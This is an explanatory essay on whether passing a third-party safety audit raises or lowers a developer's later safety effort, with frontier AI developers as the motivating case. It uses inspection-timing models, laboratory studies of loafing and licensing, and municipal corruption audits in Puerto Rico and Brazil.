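# Whether third-party safety audits change developers' later safety effort

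## What an audit could do to later effort, and how one would know

In a third-party safety audit, a body that is neither the organisation nor its customer examines the organisation's claims or practices and states a conclusion. Outsiders have long examined company accounts, food supply chains and consumer products this way, and they have recently begun to test the systems of frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI at or near the state of the art. The question is whether a developer that passes a safety audit in January is more or less careful in June than it would have been without the audit.

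An auditor's report cannot show whether the audit changed the developer's later safety effort, because it describes the developer at the time of the audit. Later safety depends on that effort, meaning the money, staff time and attention the developer devotes to preventing harm and the delays it accepts to do so. An audit is worth more than the faults it found if it also improves the developer's habits, but it may be worth much less if it lets the developer relax for the rest of the year.

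### Audits, inspections, certificates and passes

Industries use the words "audit", "inspection" and "certification" loosely. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two bodies that set most international technical standards, comes closest to a common vocabulary. It defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing meets requirements set in advance. An inspection is an examination to determine whether the thing meets requirements, which may be quite general and applied using the inspector's professional judgement. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the thing meets the requirements. The statement is not in itself a legal guarantee, and keeping it valid takes repeated checks, which the standard calls surveillance.

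A company can go through an audit without receiving a certificate. In the broad sense that matters for later effort, a pass is any result that lets the company go on as before, whether that is a certificate, a clean report or no adverse finding.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant whom the company hires and controls counts as the company itself, and regulators count as second parties, alongside purchasers, because they act for users. The distinction between regulators and third parties matters little for later effort, because a government inspector, like a third-party auditor, is neither the firm nor its customer, and the firm can pass or fail the inspection.

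### Why outsiders cannot simply watch

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose effort it cannot directly see. Here the developer is the agent, and its customers, its regulators and the public are the principals.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a short guide to the work behind that year's economics prize, explains that the difficulty arises only when the parties' interests conflict and the principal cannot observe everything the agent does. Its example of this problem, called moral hazard, is a fully insured driver who may grow careless because somebody else pays for the crash. The insurer cannot exclude carelessness from the policy because it cannot watch every journey. A developer is in the driver's position to the extent that other people bear the harm its systems cause.

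An audit lets the principals observe the agent's conduct for a limited time. After that, they again have to judge the agent by results, which depend on both effort and luck.

### Routes down and routes up

Passing could lower a developer's effort in several ways:

- The next check is far off. If nobody will look again until next January, care taken in March earns nothing with the auditor (economists have worked this out formally for different inspection dates).
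- The developer has earned a good name and can spend it. Customers who believe that it is careful may take a long time to notice a change.
- Its staff learn that detection is unlikely. If they knew of a weakness and the auditor missed it, they will rate the auditor lower from then on.
- It leans on the auditor to find faults, and checks its own work less closely.
- It feels licensed by its good conduct, as people sometimes do after a good deed.

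Other routes lead upwards:

- The auditor finds faults and the developer fixes them.
- Preparing for the audit builds routines, such as logs, written procedures and named people in charge, and these cost less to keep up than they did to start.
- Detection looks likelier than before, because the auditor found something that the staff had thought nobody would find.
- The developer now has a good name to lose.

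Two of the ways an audit could raise later effort could also lower it. An audit could lead staff to fear detection or to discount it, depending on how the auditor's findings compare with what staff already knew. Reputation can also work either way. In a model of career concerns that the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1982, employees work to impress future employers. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary, people at the start of their careers may work excessively hard, while older people without this incentive tend to slack off. A developer that has proved itself might also slack off, though it might not if customers keep watching and would leave at the first bad sign.

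For AI, there is some evidence that audits increase safety effort. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government testers in Britain and the United States identified safety issues before release, which the developers then addressed, and that developers have credited outside review with strengthening their internal evaluations. It also suggests, without measurements, that expecting a review may prompt earlier investment in safeguards and that passing a rigorous audit gives a developer an edge with buyers. The paper makes a case for auditing, and several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI systems. The fixes it cites came before release, and none of its evidence covers effort six months later.

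### Leaning on the other checker

The fourth downward route resembles social loafing, psychologists' term for putting less effort into a task as part of a team than one would alone. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session, but in the last block it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

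It matters whether the developer checks before or after the auditor. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people who checked first did not reduce their effort. In Cymek's own second experiment, second checkers who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching than first checkers did. When she hid the marks in a separate experiment, she found no loafing. The laboratory evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a developer to reduce its effort before an audit. It gives more reason to worry about the months after a pass, when the developer's engineers re-examine a system that the auditor has already marked as sound. However, a company with its business at stake may behave very differently from students in a laboratory.

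Even if a developer's staff rely on an auditor and check less carefully, the two together can also catch more faults than the staff would alone at full effort. Cymek calculates that two independent checkers who each catch 70% of faults will together catch 91%. If the staff ease off and catch only 50%, the pair still catches 85%, compared with 70% for the staff alone at full effort. But at that reduced effort, the staff would catch only 50% of the faults that arise after the auditor leaves.

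### Feeling licensed

Moral licensing occurs when someone who has behaved well goes on to behave less well. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment in which researchers set up a firm, hired more than 1,500 workers and introduced corporate good works for some of them. With the good works in place, 24% more employees shirked their main duties, which the researchers interpreted as licensing. The result is suggestive for audits because the employees shirked after their own company had done good, much as a developer's staff might relax after the developer passes an audit.

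The wider evidence on licensing is less reliable. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias (journals' tendency to publish positive results), the licensing effect, measured as the difference between groups, was 0.51 standard deviations when other people were observing the participants and −0.01, or almost zero, when they were not. People seem to rely on the credit they have with observers. An audit pass often has an audience, so the larger figure may be the relevant one, but licensing then looks much like the second route on the list, in which a developer draws on its good reputation.

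### One fall in effort, several explanations

Suppose a researcher could count the hours developers spend on safety testing, which is unrealistic. In an invented example, four developers pass an audit in January, and in June each spends 100 hours a week on testing. Unaudited developers spend 120 hours a week throughout.

| Developer and what happened | Autumn | January, as recorded | June | June without the audit | Effect of the audit in June |
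|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slack after a pass | 120 | 140 | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| B: fade-out | 100 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| C: selection effect | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D: regression to the mean | 100 | 140 (true figure 100) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Only A has slackened because it passed. It worked harder for the audit, then dropped below the level it would have kept up without one. B also worked harder for the audit but then returned to its old level, so the audit had no lasting effect. C never changed its effort. It was already less careful than the unaudited developers before the audit, which is a selection effect. D didn't change its effort either. The auditor happened to sample an unusually busy week, and the next reading was ordinary. This is regression to the mean, and it will be common among companies that pass, because a lucky reading helps a company to pass.

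A researcher who compares January with June sees a fall of 40 hours at A, B and D. Comparing the June figures with those of unaudited developers gives a shortfall of 20 hours at all four companies. With either method, the researcher would wrongly conclude that some companies had slackened.

Nobody can observe the column that would settle the matter, June without the audit. The best substitute is for a regulator to choose whom to audit by lottery. The audited and unaudited groups then start out alike on average, and the unaudited group shows roughly what the audited group would have done without an audit. If the audited group's effort sinks back to the unaudited group's level, that is fade-out, and if it sinks below that level, that is slack. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws similar advice on pay from contract theory, which is that a firm should judge its manager by its share price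 relative to similar firms, to remove the effect of luck common to the whole industry.

Even if a lottery decides which companies are audited, those not chosen may expect an audit the next year and increase their safety effort in the meantime, which hides part of the audit's benefit. The researcher also needs to measure effort at several dates, because a company that slackens later may still do more safety work over the whole year. Company A gained 20 hours a week in January and lost 20 in June, so its total depends on how long each phase lasted.

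One more case does not appear in the table. Suppose developer C's filter for blocking dangerous requests stopped working in November. The auditor does not test the filter, C passes the audit, and in February the filter lets a dangerous request through. The audit missed a fault that already existed, and C's safety effort did not change.

### Effort, recorded compliance and accidents

In practice hardly anyone can count hours as in the table, so researchers use what they can get, usually compliance records or accident counts.

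Even hours are an imperfect measure of effort. Cymek and colleagues tracked how long students searched and how much of each board they uncovered. Both groups took their time and searched almost the whole surface, but the group working after the robot found fewer of the defects the robot had missed. They suspect that students in this group kept searching but paid less attention. Effort can also fall without a measurable loss in results. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, the second checkers searched for less time than the first and found about as many targets.

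Recorded compliance, the extent to which documents and test results meet the stated requirements, can improve while effort on everything else declines. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of teachers who are paid according to test scores and may neglect creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to measure. A developer could likewise improve the evaluations that its auditor reads and neglect the ones that the auditor never asks for. Good records would then be compatible with more effort, less effort or the same effort spent on different things.

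People ultimately care about accidents, but serious ones are rare and depend heavily on luck. In another invented case, a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each month, and a slack one has a 3% chance. Over the three months after passing an audit, the chance of at least one accident is about 6% for the careful developer and 9% for the slack one. If an observer initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or slack, an accident should raise their estimate that it is slack to about 60%. That is enough to justify an investigation, but it is weak evidence for concluding that the developer is slack.

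An accident soon after a passed audit is weaker evidence than it seems that the audit reduced safety effort. If every company in an industry passes an audit each January, every accident happens within a year of a pass, and about half happen within six months if accidents are spread evenly over the year. The product may also have changed since the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. The accident may also involve something the auditor never examined, since the public often believes that an audit guarantees more than the auditor undertook to check, which Brundage and colleagues call the expectations gap.

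To show that a developer slackened after passing an audit, an investigator would have to establish when the fault arose. If it was there before the audit, the auditor missed it. If it arose afterwards, the investigator would need to check whether the developer had cut its testing, staff or attention since passing, and whether similar companies that had not passed an audit had done the same.

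## How the date of the next inspection changes the incentive to be careful

The simplest reason for a developer to relax after passing an audit is that the next one is a long way off. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out how long a gap between inspections is too long. Their model has a firm and a regulator, and their examples come from schools, restaurants and aircraft. A developer and its auditor fit the same roles if the auditor publishes its findings.

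### A firm that lives on its reputation

At any moment the firm's product has either high or low quality. For a developer, high quality could mean that the safeguards on its system work. Quality can change only when a shock occurs, which happens at random, on average λ times a year. A shock might be a new version of the product, a new method of attack or the loss of a key engineer. After a shock, quality is high with a probability equal to the firm's effort at the time of the shock. Effort runs from zero to a maximum below one, so even a firm that makes the maximum effort sometimes ends up with low quality.

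Outsiders cannot see the firm's effort or quality, but the regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's current quality to everybody. The firm's reputation is the probability that the public assigns to its quality being high. Reputation jumps to one after a good result and to zero after a bad one. Between inspections, it drifts towards the level the public expects of such a firm in the long run.

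The firm earns in proportion to its reputation. It earns 1 a year if everyone is sure that its quality is high, and 0.6 a year if they think this is 60% likely. A unit of effort costs k a year, and the firm discounts future earnings at a rate of r a year. There are no fines, and in the basic model the public learns about quality only from inspections, so effort raises the firm's earnings only by influencing inspection results.

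If the inspector arrives today, a good result puts the firm's reputation one point higher than a bad result would. This gap closes at rate λ because every shock makes the old result less informative. The gap is worth 1/(r+λ) to the firm when added up over the following years and discounted at rate r.

Effort made before the inspection is worth less than that. An extra unit of effort at time t improves quality at rate λ, but the improvement has to survive until the inspection at time T, and the firm has to wait for the reward. Both the risk and the wait shrink the benefit, by a combined factor of e^(−(r+λ)(T−t)), where e is the constant 2.718. Full effort pays when the benefit is at least k, which gives the condition

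E[e^(−(r+λ)(T−t))] ≥ q, where q = k(r+λ)/λ.

E denotes an average over the possible dates of the next inspection, since the firm may not know when it will happen. The left side is close to 1 when an inspection is imminent and close to 0 when it is remote. The right side, q, is the threshold, and it rises with the cost of effort. To keep the firm at full effort throughout, the regulator has to satisfy the condition at every moment between inspections. If q is above 1, no inspection schedule can sustain full effort, because effort would not be worthwhile for the firm even if the public could see quality continuously.

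### A worked example

This example uses r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.5, with time in years. These values are illustrative and come from a numerical example by Varas and colleagues, not from measurements of real firms. Shocks arrive about once a year, and a year of effort at a level of one would cost half of what a firm with a perfect reputation earns. The hurdle is q = 0.5 × 1.1 / 1 = 0.55.

If the firm knows the inspection dates, its incentive is weakest just after an inspection. The longest gap that still sustains full effort is the one at which the condition only just holds at that point:

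ln(1/q) / (r+λ) = ln(1/0.55) / 1.1 = 0.598 / 1.1 = 0.54 years, or about 6.5 months.

A yearly audit is too rare to keep the firm careful all year. The day after the audit, a unit of effort costs 0.50 and brings the firm 0.30. Six months later it brings 0.52, and the day before the next audit it brings 0.91. The firm therefore makes no effort for roughly the first 5.5 months and full effort for the remaining 6.5. The switch is sudden because every unit of effort is assumed to cost the same. If each further unit cost more than the last, effort could rise gradually as the audit approached.

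The idle months make high quality less likely. Suppose maximum effort is 0.9 and the firm has just passed. After 5.5 months without effort, the probability that its quality is still high is 63%, compared with 96% for a firm that kept working. By the next audit the idle firm has recovered only part of the loss, and its chance of passing is 75% instead of 94%. The auditor will catch some of these firms, but many will pass because they repaired the damage in time or were lucky.

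With random inspections, the firm faces the same chance of a visit every day, however recently the inspector came. If inspections arrive at an average rate of m a year, the left side of the condition becomes m/(m+r+λ). Setting this equal to q gives the lowest rate that sustains full effort:

m = (r+λ) × q/(1−q) = 1.1 × 0.55/0.45 = 1.34 inspections a year.

The average gap is 1/1.34 = 0.74 years, or about 9 months. The regulator needs 1.84 scheduled inspections a year to get the same effort, because each scheduled gap has to be short enough to sustain that effort when the incentive is weakest, and the incentive is then stronger than necessary for the rest of the gap.

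If quality goes out of date faster, with shocks four times a year (λ = 4), the hurdle falls slightly, to 0.5 × 4.1 / 4 = 0.5125, because effort also affects quality sooner. But today's effort is much less likely to matter at a distant inspection, so the longest scheduled gap shrinks to ln(1/0.5125) / 4.1 = 0.163 years, about two months. Random inspections must occur at a rate of 4.1 × 0.5125/0.4875 = 4.31 a year, or every 12 weeks on average.

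| Shocks a year (λ) | Cost of effort (k) | Hurdle (q) | Longest scheduled gap | Average random gap | Weak spell after a yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 6.5 months | 9 months | 5.5 months |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 2 months | 12 weeks | 10 months |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 16.5 months | 39 months | none |

The last row shows that a yearly audit can be enough. With λ = 1, the weak spell disappears once k falls below about 0.30. Frontier AI is probably closer to the second row, because audit conclusions about it go out of date quickly. With monthly shocks (λ = 12) and k = 0.5, scheduled audits could be at most about three weeks apart without creating a weak spell.

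### The same weak spell after a pass and after a fail

In this model, the firm's incentive to make an effort depends on the time until the next inspection, not on whether it passed or failed the last one. Effort reduces a high-quality firm's chance of falling to low quality by exactly as much as it raises a low-quality firm's chance of recovering. The cost of effort is also the same for both, and because earnings are proportional to reputation, a given gain in reputation is worth the same whether the firm's reputation is good or bad. The incentive doesn't depend on whether the firm knows its own quality either, which makes the model easier to apply to AI, where a developer may be unsure whether its safeguards work.

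Under a yearly timetable, a firm that fails its inspection in January reduces its safety effort through the spring, just as a firm that passes does. Comparing the two groups would show no difference in effort, even though both had reduced it.

The drop is also a fade-out rather than slack in the strict sense, because effort falls only to what it would be without inspections. In the basic model, a firm that is never inspected makes no effort, because nobody would find out. The yearly audit adds 6.5 months of effort, and effort is zero in the other months.

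Many firms have other reasons to maintain quality, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping their engineers. Varas and colleagues extend the condition to a firm that values quality directly, and the extra value lowers the hurdle. If high quality is worth 0.3 a year to the firm in the first example, whatever the public believes, the hurdle drops from 0.55 to 0.25 and the longest scheduled gap grows to 15 months. A yearly audit then keeps the firm at full effort all year. If the extra value is too small for that, the firm still has a weak spell, but the prospect of an audit never makes effort less attractive than it would be without audits. An audit could push effort below that level only through some other effect, such as staff relying on the auditor's findings.

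### Why a regulator might still announce the date

Random inspections motivate the firm more cheaply, but the regulator learns almost nothing from some of them. A month after a good result, a firm with a maximum effort of 0.9 that keeps working still has a 99% chance of having high quality, so an inspection then will nearly always confirm what everyone already believed. Uncertainty about quality grows with time, so a regulator who mainly wants information does better to wait and inspect on a fixed date.

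In Varas and colleagues' model, the regulator benefits from knowing which firms are good, for instance because it can steer pupils towards better schools. If the firm needs no incentive to make an effort, scheduled reviews are best. If the information is valuable only for its effect on effort, the best policy is random, with the same chance of an inspection every day. Scheduled inspections tend to be better when inspections are cheap, and random ones when inspections or effort are costly. They cite restaurant hygiene inspections in the United States, which are typically random, and aircraft maintenance, where some checks fall due every 400 to 600 flight hours.

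When both aims matter, the best policy can combine the two methods. The regulator leaves every firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, inspects some of them when the period ends, and puts the rest in a pool from which it draws at random. In one example, with r, λ and k as above and quality that varies continuously, the quiet period lasts 0.16 years, or about eight weeks. The formulas then imply that the regulator inspects about 24% of firms when the period ends, and that the others wait an average of nine more months. A recently inspected firm knows it won't be inspected for eight weeks, but the 24% chance of an inspection immediately afterwards is just enough to make it keep up its effort.

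Varas and colleagues consider only policies that keep the firm at full effort, so the case for scheduled reviews does not justify letting the firm make no effort for months. For the same reason, even their purely scheduled reviews are never further apart than the longest gap in the table. A regulator that found such reviews too expensive might prefer to accept less than full effort, but they do not work out when that would be sensible.

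### Blurred inspections, fines and outside news

Real inspections do not reveal everything. Suppose a random half of inspections are inconclusive and leave the public's belief unchanged. In the first example, the average random gap then has to halve, from 9 months to 4.5, and the longest scheduled gap falls from 6.5 months to about 3.7. This failure is mild because everyone knows which inspections were inconclusive. An auditor that sometimes passes a bad product does more damage, since a pass is then weaker evidence of quality and the firm gains less by deserving one. Inspecting more often helps only if a later inspection can find what an earlier one missed. An auditor that runs the same tests every time may keep missing the same fault, in which case it makes sense to space out the visits and change the tests.

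Fines work in the other direction. Under the yearly audit in the first example, effort just after an audit would be worthwhile if failing the next one cost the firm 1.50 in total. Lost reputation accounts for 0.91 of that. A fine of about 0.40 per failed audit would cover the remaining 0.59, because a firm that fails one audit is more likely to fail the next and be fined again. Each fine would be nearly five months' earnings for a firm with a perfect reputation. With unlimited fines, the regulator could inspect very rarely and punish very heavily. Varas and colleagues leave fines out because regulators often cannot impose large ones, and they expect that limited fines would strengthen the case for scheduled reviews.

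The public may also learn about a firm's quality from customers, journalists or accidents. If this news arrives at random, regardless of quality, the best inspection policy keeps the same shape. If bad quality makes the news, the firm's incentive to work grows with its reputation, and Varas and colleagues find that the regulator can inspect well-regarded firms less often. A firm that has just passed then has more to lose from a scandal, which is a reason to expect more effort after a pass than after a fail.

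The assumption that earnings rise in proportion to reputation also matters. Varas and colleagues mention restaurants, whose customers may stay away altogether if hygiene seems doubtful. An AI developer whose biggest buyers insist on a certificate is in a similar position. It might work very hard to keep the certificate but see little point in exceeding its requirements, and the equality between passing and failing firms would no longer hold.

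### An inspector who might not turn up

The random policy requires the regulator to announce an average inspection rate and keep to it, paying for inspections even when it is confident of what they will find. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) drops the assumption that the regulator can make this commitment.

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the firm knows whether it complies with the rules and reports any lapse to the inspector. When it first admits a lapse, it pays a lump sum that grows with the time since the last inspection, so it gains nothing by delaying. It then pays a steady fine, without being inspected, for as long as it admits to the lapse. While it claims to comply, the inspector visits at fixed intervals and imposes the largest possible fine if the claim is false. Achim and Knoepfle show that this system can keep the firm honest and at full effort throughout, including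 in the weeks just after it passes an inspection.

Fixed dates discourage the inspector from skipping inspections. Skipping is tempting because the firm tells the truth, so each inspection costs money and only confirms what the inspector already knows. If the inspector misses an announced date, the firm notices at once and stops trying. With random dates, the firm cannot tell whether the inspector skipped an inspection or none was due. Random timing therefore saves money only if the inspector can commit to carrying out the inspections. This saving grows as compliance becomes less persistent, because the cost of scheduled inspections eventually rises without limit while the cost of random ones keeps falling.

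Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make a promise of random inspections credible. One is to have one body choose the dates and another bear the cost. In German banking supervision, for example, the European Central Bank or the supervisory agency BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021, so a sudden drop in inspections would be hard to hide.

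Publishing results would work less well for frontier AI because there are so few developers. At the random rate in the first example, an inspector with four developers on its list would, by chance, go three months without visiting any of them about a quarter of the time, so an outsider who saw no inspections in that period could not conclude much.

Self-reporting needs to be backed by inspections. Achim and Knoepfle open with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had come to trust manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. A congressional investigation largely blamed insufficient oversight. The case illustrates what can happen when inspectors stay away, but it is not evidence that an outside audit made Boeing less careful.

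### Preventing breakdowns and seeking breakthroughs

The best timing also depends on the firm's task. Achim and Knoepfle describe related work in which an inspector that can commit does best with random inspections if the task is to avoid a breakdown, and with scheduled ones if it is to achieve a breakthrough.

Neglect changes how long a firm expects to keep operating. Suppose that a plant which neglects its maintenance has a 50% chance each year of an accident that closes it. Only a quarter of such plants would still be open for an inspection two years away, so the threat of being caught then would do little to deter a manager tempted to cut corners. If the inspection were three months away, 84% would still be open. With random inspections, an early visit is always possible. By contrast, a laboratory that idles instead of looking for a discovery prolongs its project, so the project will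 almost certainly still be running when the inspector arrives on the announced date.

Much of a developer's safety work, such as monitoring for misuse and keeping filters up to date, is maintenance in this sense, so the argument supports surprise checks on it. Research into new safeguards looks more like the search for a breakthrough. But the argument for surprise checks assumes that a breakdown ends the firm's project. A developer that expects to survive an accident still has to worry about a distant inspection, so this advantage of random timing is smaller.

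### When a pass buys trust

Passing an inspection has no special effect on effort in the model of Varas and colleagues, but it does in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025). In the latter model, the inspector can neither commit to future decisions nor impose fines. It decides from day to day whether to let the firm continue, as an aid donor decides whether to keep paying, and it inspects only when it wants information.

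After a pass, the inspector is sure that quality is high and has no reason to pay for another inspection. The firm knows this and makes no effort. The inspector realizes the firm is making no effort, so trust declines over time, but for a while it remains too high for an inspection to be worth the money. Once trust has fallen far enough, the inspector begins to check at random, and the firm makes a partial effort, which increases as trust declines further.

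Failing an inspection can have the opposite effect. The inspector withdraws its approval, and the firm works at full effort to get it back. After a fixed time the inspector checks again, and if quality is high, it restores approval and the cycle restarts. Under some conditions, however, the firm may give up after a fail because it expects no further inspection, and the inspector may not return because it expects the firm to make no effort.

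More inspection always gives the firm more reason to work. But when trust is high, the more the inspector believes the firm has worked, the less it gains by checking, because it is already fairly confident of the result. If the inspector could rely on the firm for full effort, it would not inspect, and full effort would then not be worthwhile for the firm. Effort and inspection therefore settle at intermediate levels. When trust is low, past effort makes an inspection more attractive, because a good result would allow the inspector to resume a profitable relationship.

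Cheaper inspections can make a firm less careful because they lead the inspector to check more often, which shortens the period after each pass when the firm can relax. That period is part of what makes approval worth having, so if it shrinks, the firm may stop making any effort. Achim and Knoepfle show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. A firm that earns a great deal from approval would keep making an effort.

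Studies of foreign aid to Pakistan and Kenya describe a similar cycle of rising corruption, frozen funds, reforms and resumed aid. These histories fit the model, but donors and governments had many other reasons to act as they did. Inspection records that include failures would test the model better. If effort depends on the date of the next inspection, it should fall after a scheduled inspection whatever the result, but if it depends on trust, it should fall after a pass and may rise after a fail.

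## Mayors after municipal audits in Puerto Rico and Brazil

Local government offers a way to test these ideas, because some public auditors publish both good and bad reports on mayors and return years later for another audit. The auditors count corrupt acts rather than safety lapses, and mayors answer to voters, whereas developers answer to customers. But outsiders see as little of a mayor's conduct between audits as they do of a developer's.

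*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found that mayors in Puerto Rico were less corrupt when an audit report was due before an election, but no less corrupt by the next audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) found a more lasting effect in Brazil, where municipalities that had been audited once before were still somewhat less corrupt when the auditors returned. Neither study shows that passing an audit made mayors more corrupt, although the Puerto Rican study includes a model in which a mayor with a proven record becomes more corrupt.

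### Puerto Rico's fixed order of audits

The Office of the Comptroller of Puerto Rico, which is independent of the governor's administration, has audited the island's municipalities since 1953. By law, it must audit each one every second fiscal year, but limited resources can cause delays. It audits the 78 municipalities in an order it set in the 1950s, and starts again when it reaches the end. About ten auditors examine each municipality's accounts, building works and public services, and interview officials and residents. The mayor may contest a preliminary report before the office presents the final one to the press.

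Municipal elections take place every four years, and the order of audits doesn't depend on them, so some mayors face voters soon after their report comes out, while others have already faced them. Bobonis and colleagues compared these two groups. In a 2012 draft of their study, which covers reports from 1987 to 2005, the pre-election group consists of municipalities whose reports appeared in the two years before an election, and the post-election group consists of those whose reports appeared in the two years after it.

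The researchers counted a finding as corrupt if a municipal employee gained money or political advantage from the act. In Maunabo in 1997, for example, auditors found that the municipality had awarded about $138,000 of road contracts as four separate projects, which avoided a public auction. The researchers counted poor bookkeeping only if it covered up corruption. Some municipalities received several reports in one round, so the researchers divided the number of corrupt findings by the number of reports.

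The comparison depends on voters paying more attention to fresh news. After Hurricane Georges in 1998, two municipalities overpaid for debris removal, by about $2.94 million in Maricao and $0.75 million in Hormigueros, according to the comptroller's office. The Maricao report came out in 2001, just after an election, and the mayor won again in 2004. In Hormigueros, a court convicted the former mayor of extortion and bribery. Voters, unlike prosecutors, have to wait for an election to act on a report, and by then they may have forgotten it.

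The study measures only how much difference it makes when the audit report arrives in time for an election. It cannot show what mayors would do without audits, because every municipality gets audited.

### How a mayor can spend a good reputation

The draft includes a model of why the benefit of an audit might not last. Politicians in the model are either good or corrupt. Good ones choose how much effort to put into honest administration, from 0 to 1, and corrupt ones make none. Voters cannot see a politician's type. They can see whether the municipality delivers a public service, which happens with a probability equal to the mayor's effort, and in some terms an audit also shows them the effort itself. The mayor knows whether an audit is coming. At each election, voters choose between the incumbent and a challenger they know nothing about.

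Suppose that 60% of challengers are good and that a good mayor who has not yet proved himself makes an effort of 0.8 on average. From a challenger, voters can expect

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48.

Voters already know that a proven incumbent is good, so he only has to match this figure to be worth keeping. His effort therefore falls from 0.8 in his first term to 0.48 in later terms, a 40% drop.

Voters would prefer to hold the mayor to an effort of 0.8, but they cannot credibly threaten to remove him for falling short of it. If he makes an effort of 0.6, removing him would exchange 0.6 for an expected 0.48, and he knows voters would not want that. The model considers only voting rules that voters would be willing to carry out when the time came.

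The room for relaxing depends on the challengers. If 90% of them were good and an unproven good mayor still made an effort of 0.8, a proven one would have to make an effort of 0.72. The draft reports some sign of this in the data: the audits had a somewhat more lasting effect where the previous election had been close, although the estimates are imprecise. (Whether a company's customers would weigh it against an untried rival in this way is a separate question.)

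An audit affects both the current term and the next one. A first-term mayor works harder in an audited term because voters will see his effort directly, so he no longer depends on luck to prove himself. For example, an unproven good mayor might make an effort of 0.9 in a term with an audit and 0.7 in a term without one, which averages 0.8 if half of all terms have an audit. After an audited first term, voters keep every good mayor and replace every corrupt one. If 60% of new mayors are good, the chance that the mayor in the next term is good is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. Without an audit, voters keep only the good mayors who manage to deliver the service, who make up 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of first-term mayors. Voters replace the other 58%, so the chance of a good mayor in the next term is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.6 = 77%.

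The municipality is more likely to have a good mayor after an audit, but the mayor's expected effort next term is 0.48 whether or not there was an audit this term. This is because a proven mayor makes an effort of 0.48, and a newcomer makes the same effort on average.

In this model, an individual mayor relaxes once he has proved himself. This is not strictly slack after a pass, because he could also prove himself by delivering visible services and would then relax in the same way. For the municipality as a whole, the model predicts fade-out. A mayor can relax only if voters have learned that he is good, whereas in the inspection-date model effort falls equally after a good and a bad result.

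The prospect of another audit does not always make a proven mayor work harder, but the draft shows that it does if challengers are good enough or if the burden of extra effort rises steeply enough. Under those conditions, regular audits keep bringing a benefit even though the effect of each one fades.

### Corruption at the next audit

Bobonis and colleagues report in the published article that corruption was considerably lower where audits came before an election, but that these municipalities showed no lower levels in subsequent audits. The 2012 draft gives the average number of corrupt findings per report:

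| Audit | Findings | Pre-election group | Post-election group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier audits | All | about 1.6 | about 1.6 | not distinguishable from zero |
| Around the election | All | 0.80 | 2.17 | 1.37 |
| Next audit | All | 1.25 | 1.62 | 0.37, not distinguishable from zero |
| Around the election | Mayor or vice-mayor only | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Next audit | Mayor or vice-mayor only | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

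In the pre-election group, corrupt findings rose from 0.80 to 1.25, still below the 1.62 in the comparison group and the 1.6 that both groups had recorded in earlier audits. The improvement faded, but mayors in the pre-election group did not become measurably worse than the others. Without these comparisons, the rise could be mistaken for a sign that mayors had relaxed after a good audit.

The draft also adjusts for differences between municipalities and mayors, and for the timing of the next audit. After these adjustments, the pre-election group had 66% fewer findings of corruption around the election and 10% fewer at the next audit, though the 10% difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

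Part of the gap around the election arose because the comparison group's figure rose from about 1.6 to 2.17. Some of that rise could be chance. Mayors who knew their report would appear after the election may also have taken advantage of the delay, in which case the 66% overstates how much the early reports improved conduct.

The study covers only 78 municipalities, so its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate lasting effect in either direction. Where the incumbent stood for re-election, the draft's estimates suggest slightly more corruption at the next audit in the pre-election group, but a reduction of up to 32% is also plausible. The estimate for cases that the comptroller referred to the Department of Justice leans further towards slack. In the same municipalities, the pre-election group had about a third of a case more per report at the next audit, with a plausible range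 from 0.065 fewer to, if the range is symmetrical, about 0.7 more. This is weak evidence for slack, from one measure in a subgroup.

The fade-out also has a simpler explanation than spent reputation. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), two economists who studied Brazilian audits, point out that once extra scrutiny ends, a mayor faces the same risk of detection as before. He should then return to his old level of corruption, but has no reason to exceed it. They consider the published results from Puerto Rico consistent with this account. It requires no assumptions about what voters believe, and it predicts the same result at the next audit as the reputation model does, so the averages in the table can't be used to decide between them.

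### Mayors with clean reports

Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe made a stronger claim in early versions of their work. In the abstract of a draft, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (2011), they concluded that politicians exploit an improved reputation by extracting more from office. If so, the effect should be clearest among mayors with clean reports, because they had the best reputations to exploit.

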